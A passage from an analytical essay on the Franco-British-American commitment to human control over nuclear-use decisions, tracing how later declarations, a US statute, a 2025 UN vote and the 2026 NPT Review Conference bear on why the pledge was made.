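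The simpler version is also the one that spread. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia said it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, describes this as a line its writer had not seen from Moscow before.

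India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have taken similar positions. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to the Arms Control Association. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the United Nations that the decision to use them "should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan went further by endorsing the three governments' full sentence in 2024, and it has urged all nuclear-weapon States to accept the principle.

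Except for Pakistan, these governments promised roughly what the American commission on AI had recommended in 2021, to reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. They did not clearly promise to keep a person in the steps that inform that decision. The Arms Control Association notes that the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. If the aim had been to make rivals less afraid of one another's automation, one would expect the governments to have tried to find out what the promises meant.

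On balance, the requests for matching promises modestly favour the view that the governments were responding to AI. Dean invited both China and Russia to make a statement and accused no one of withholding one, which fits a general worry about automation better than a wish to isolate Moscow. Those who think the governments were recording existing practice can reply that a state that has written down a good practice may later want others to do the same. They can add that Washington began asking only in 2023, when the pledge already existed and AI was in the news.

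### Did later texts tie the promise to AI?

The documents after 2022 link human control to AI much more clearly than those from that year. The joint paper and the American pledge do not mention AI. The Hague declaration was entirely about AI, and reporters read its sentence on nuclear weapons in that light. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the sentence as keeping AI out of any role in the use of nuclear weapons. This overstates the commitment, because a program can sort radar data while a person keeps control. But the misreading shows how easily people took a commitment to human control as a ban on AI once it appeared in a document about AI.

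The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI. It repeats the three governments' wording from "human control and involvement" to "nuclear weapons employment", introduced by the phrase "it is especially crucial". France, Britain and the United States all endorsed the blueprint, and so accepted these words as a rule about AI two years after submitting a working paper that avoided mentioning AI. This was a bigger step for France than for its allies, because its own nuclear documents had not mentioned AI.

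SIPRI records that the organisers postponed the third summit, which took place in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. It is not clear whether the text agreed there repeats the sentence. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet, reviewed in July 2026, quotes the Seoul text for the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed it, but quotes nothing from A Coruña. Kimball says that the series now lacks American, Russian and Chinese support, and that its wide agenda leaves little room for nuclear command.

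In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain principles, including "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The phrase "positive human actions" recalls the Cold War principle of positive control.

Congress protected less than the Pentagon had promised, because its principle covers the execution of a decision but not the information that leads to it. A program that assessed an attack without supervision would not obviously violate that principle. "Should not" is also mild language for a statute. Still, the statute is the only one of the American texts that a President cannot withdraw by publishing a new policy, and members of Congress evidently thought AI was the danger to guard against.

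The three governments answered the question themselves in October 2025, when they explained why they had opposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, repeats item vii in the same short paragraph as that explanation. It calls the item a "long-standing commitment", whereas in 2022 they had called it "long-standing policy". By then they evidently regarded the item as their position on AI, although its wording still did not mention AI.

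SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) lists the 2022 working paper, the Hague declaration and the Seoul Blueprint as steps in governing AI in nuclear weapons, all centred on keeping a human in the loop. This fairly describes what the sentence became, but it may mislead as history, because a reader could easily suppose that the working paper was written about the same subject as the later texts.

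French officials have not fully adopted this reading. According to the Arms Control Association, their latest national report recalls the 2022 commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use", which would fit a statement mainly about who is in charge.

At least for the United States, these texts are stronger evidence for the technological view than the search for matching promises is. Washington put the sentence into a document about AI less than four months after the posture review came out, which is little time for its purpose to have changed, and some of the same administration's officials must have worked on both. But chatbots made AI a subject for foreign ministers in those same months, and a department that wanted something to say about nuclear weapons in The Hague already had an agreed sentence. The evidence is much weaker for France, whose officials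 repeated the words about AI in Seoul and New York mainly alongside others.

### Did the three governments vote with states without nuclear weapons?

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution gave the three governments a chance to side with states without nuclear weapons on a subject where they had already made a promise.

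The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon States that had not yet done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this principle, including an assurance that these systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invited them to tell other states voluntarily how they were applying it, as far as national security allowed.

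The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to UN Press, the nine opponents were France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, the United Kingdom and France therefore voted the same way as Russia, and China took a milder position than they did.

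Britain and France also voted against a text that quoted them. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of their "long-standing policy" and reproduced most of item vii. It did not attribute that sentence to the United States, although the United States had co-written the paper. The only American statement it mentioned was the one with China.

Their brief explanation was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. This is accurate as far as it goes. The Assembly listed malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination among the risks, and the only benefits it mentioned were for disarmament, such as better verification. It did not suggest that AI might help a government recognise a false alarm. A government planning to use AI for early warning would notice the omission, but it seems a weak reason to oppose a resolution that still allowed such uses.

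The three states probably had other reasons. Item vii covers only "critical" actions, a limit the resolution lacks. Taken literally, a demand for human control over whole systems would cover even the sensors. To "operationalize" the principle, the three would have to decide what human control requires at each step, which they had avoided. Reporting on it would give outsiders a way to judge them. They did not raise any of these points in their explanation, so this is a guess from the texts.

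Opposition was also partly routine. In the same speech the three governments listed five other resolutions they could not support because the texts implied that any use of nuclear weapons would devastate all mankind. Governments that usually vote against Mexico and its partners on nuclear questions may not have considered this resolution for long.

A companion vote helps to separate American motives from British and French ones. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The American delegation said that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Britain and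 France did not vote against it, so their objection was to the resolution on nuclear command and not to UN discussion of military AI in general.

A change of leadership cannot explain France's vote, because Emmanuel Macron was President in both 2022 and 2025. It could explain the American vote, and Britain had also changed its governing party in 2024. If France joined the 2022 promise mainly to win the goodwill of states without nuclear weapons, it gave up some of that goodwill for little in return in 2025, though it may have judged that unity with its two allies mattered more.

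### What happened at the 2026 Review Conference

The three governments reported separately to the treaty conference in the spring of 2026. France (2025) had submitted its report a year early, to the last preparatory meeting. Britain's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* covers its conduct since 2022 in the format that the nuclear-weapon States agreed in 2013. The United States told the conference that it had released its report late and held a side event to discuss it. The American report repeats the promise of a human in the loop, and the French one recalls the joint commitment.

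They also issued a joint statement on 21 May calling on all five nuclear-weapon States to start talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". The Arms Control Association reports that they supported better monitoring of nuclear tests as well. Its account of the statement does not mention human control, which had been on their list of risk-reduction measures four years earlier.

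In 2022 neither of the main papers from states without nuclear weapons included a request for human control. *Strategic Simplicity* reports that in 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil all called for it in working papers. Several delegations pressed for stronger language during the conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the conference president added a reference to risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", to his second draft in mid-May.

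*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear command drew unusually broad support, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate a decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and it was removed from the draft. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the reference in earlier drafts. Russia had just made a similar statement about its own forces, so it presumably objected to putting the principle into a treaty document.

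Sethi and Samudra argue that all the nuclear-armed states refused even a soft formulation so that they could keep human responsibility as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations". This claim goes further than their evidence, since the only objection they report is Russia's. A government that had already publicly promised human control would also have little left to bargain with. But neither account lists France, Britain or the United States among the defenders of the text. The three governments apparently did little to argue for a principle that they had stated in 2022 and that Russia was now blocking.

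This is a problem for the view that the promise was meant to separate them from Russia, because they kept drawing that contrast without using human control to do it. At the 2025 preparatory meeting Britain called Russia an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state", according to Dee, while France called itself a responsible one. Their explanation of vote that October criticised an unnamed nuclear-weapon State for "dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in support of a war of aggression.

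The dispute over disarmament had not eased either. Sethi and Samudra report that early drafts described nuclear risk reduction as a step towards eliminating the weapons. The last draft used "strategic risk reduction", which the New Agenda Coalition rejected because it saw the term as an opening for more conditions. At the close, France counted as progress the five nuclear-weapon States' commitment to hold a dialogue on strategic risks and examine measures that could directly help disarmament. Some States suspected the five of offering safety in place of disarmament, and they had heard similar offers in 2022.

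The votes and the silence in New York are fairly strong evidence against the idea that the governments made the promise to please states without nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it was meant to set the three countries apart from Russia, because a promise that was diplomatically useful in August 2022 might no longer have been useful by 2025. They fit quite well with one part of the technological view, that the governments wanted people to make the decision while keeping the option of using software in related tasks. The complaint about unmentioned benefits is close to a statement of that aim.

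### Has the promise outlasted the governments that made it?

The second Trump administration has kept the commitment. In October 2025 it joined Britain and France in repeating item vii. According to the Arms Control Association, it promised in its May 2026 national report to keep a human "in the loop", without exception, both in informing the President's decision to start or end nuclear use and in carrying out that decision. As of late 2026, that report appears to be the latest full statement of American policy on the subject.

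The 2026 report's wording differs slightly from the Biden administration's. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The 2026 report, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, drops those words, perhaps only to shorten a long sentence. The change could make the commitment stronger or weaker. Officials can no longer excuse an automated step by calling it unimportant, but they also no longer have to show that a person takes part in every critical step. If software ran the whole warning process and one officer read its conclusion to the President, officials could now say that a human had informed him, whereas the 2022 wording would have required them to argue that none of the automated steps was critical.

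Meanwhile the armed forces have made more use of AI in the work that informs a decision on nuclear use. In March 2026 Admiral Correll of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped to interpret "vast data streams". Kimball quotes this alongside the department's plan for an "AI-first" workforce. He thinks that a human in the loop is necessary but clearly not enough. He suggests, among other things, physically separating warning software from launch systems and barring AI from selecting nuclear targets, neither of which the administration has promised to do.

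US policy in late 2026 is therefore to keep a human in the loop, use more AI in informing and planning, and resist international rules on either, and these positions are reasonably consistent. Kimball says diplomacy to spread the principle of human control has stalled since Trump returned to office. The Biden administration had treated the promise partly as something to offer other states, while the Trump administration seems content to describe US practice.

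In 2025 Britain's Labour government joined the others in repeating the promise its Conservative predecessor had made. France has had the same President throughout, so its promise has not yet had to survive a change of President.

The sentence's survival under Trump is modest evidence that the statements recorded existing practice. His officials had no obvious wish to preserve Biden's diplomacy, and they have rejected international oversight of AI, yet they kept the sentence. The most likely reason is that it describes how American commanders already want the system to work and requires the officials to give up almost nothing. The evidence is only modest because a promise adopted out of worry about AI would also survive if the worry remained. It also does not refute the Russian explanation, since the war in Ukraine gave the three governments the same reason to seem responsible in 2025 as in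 2022. Nobody can yet say whether they would drop the sentence after a reconciliation with Moscow.

### Records that would settle the matter

Better evidence exists, but most of it is in government files. These records would help most:

- Dated drafts of the joint working paper, including anything the three governments prepared for the conference when it was due in 2020. They would show who first wrote "informing and executing". If item vii was already in a draft from before February 2022, the invasion did not cause it. If someone added it in July to fill out the list, the diplomatic explanation becomes much stronger.
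- The classified posture review that went to Congress in March 2022, with the Pentagon's comments on Chris McGuire's suggestion of mid-2021. These could confirm that the American sentence began as a rule about AI and show who widened it to cover every critical step.
- French comments on the drafts. A note asking the others not to mention AI would explain the gap in item vii that the technological view has to explain away. If the French made no such request, that view would need another explanation.
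- The British defence ministry's file on section 5.3.1 of its AI strategy, which would show why officials added "human" to the older phrase "political control" and whether they had seen an American draft.
- State Department papers on the Hague declaration between February and November 2023, for the decision to remove the nuclear sentence.

Some of this may stay secret for a long time. Historians waited about forty years for the text of Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. Accounts from the people involved could come much sooner. McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, described the American side within four years of the posture review. The British and French officials who negotiated the joint paper would know whether anyone discussed AI during the negotiations, but none of them seems to have published a similar account.
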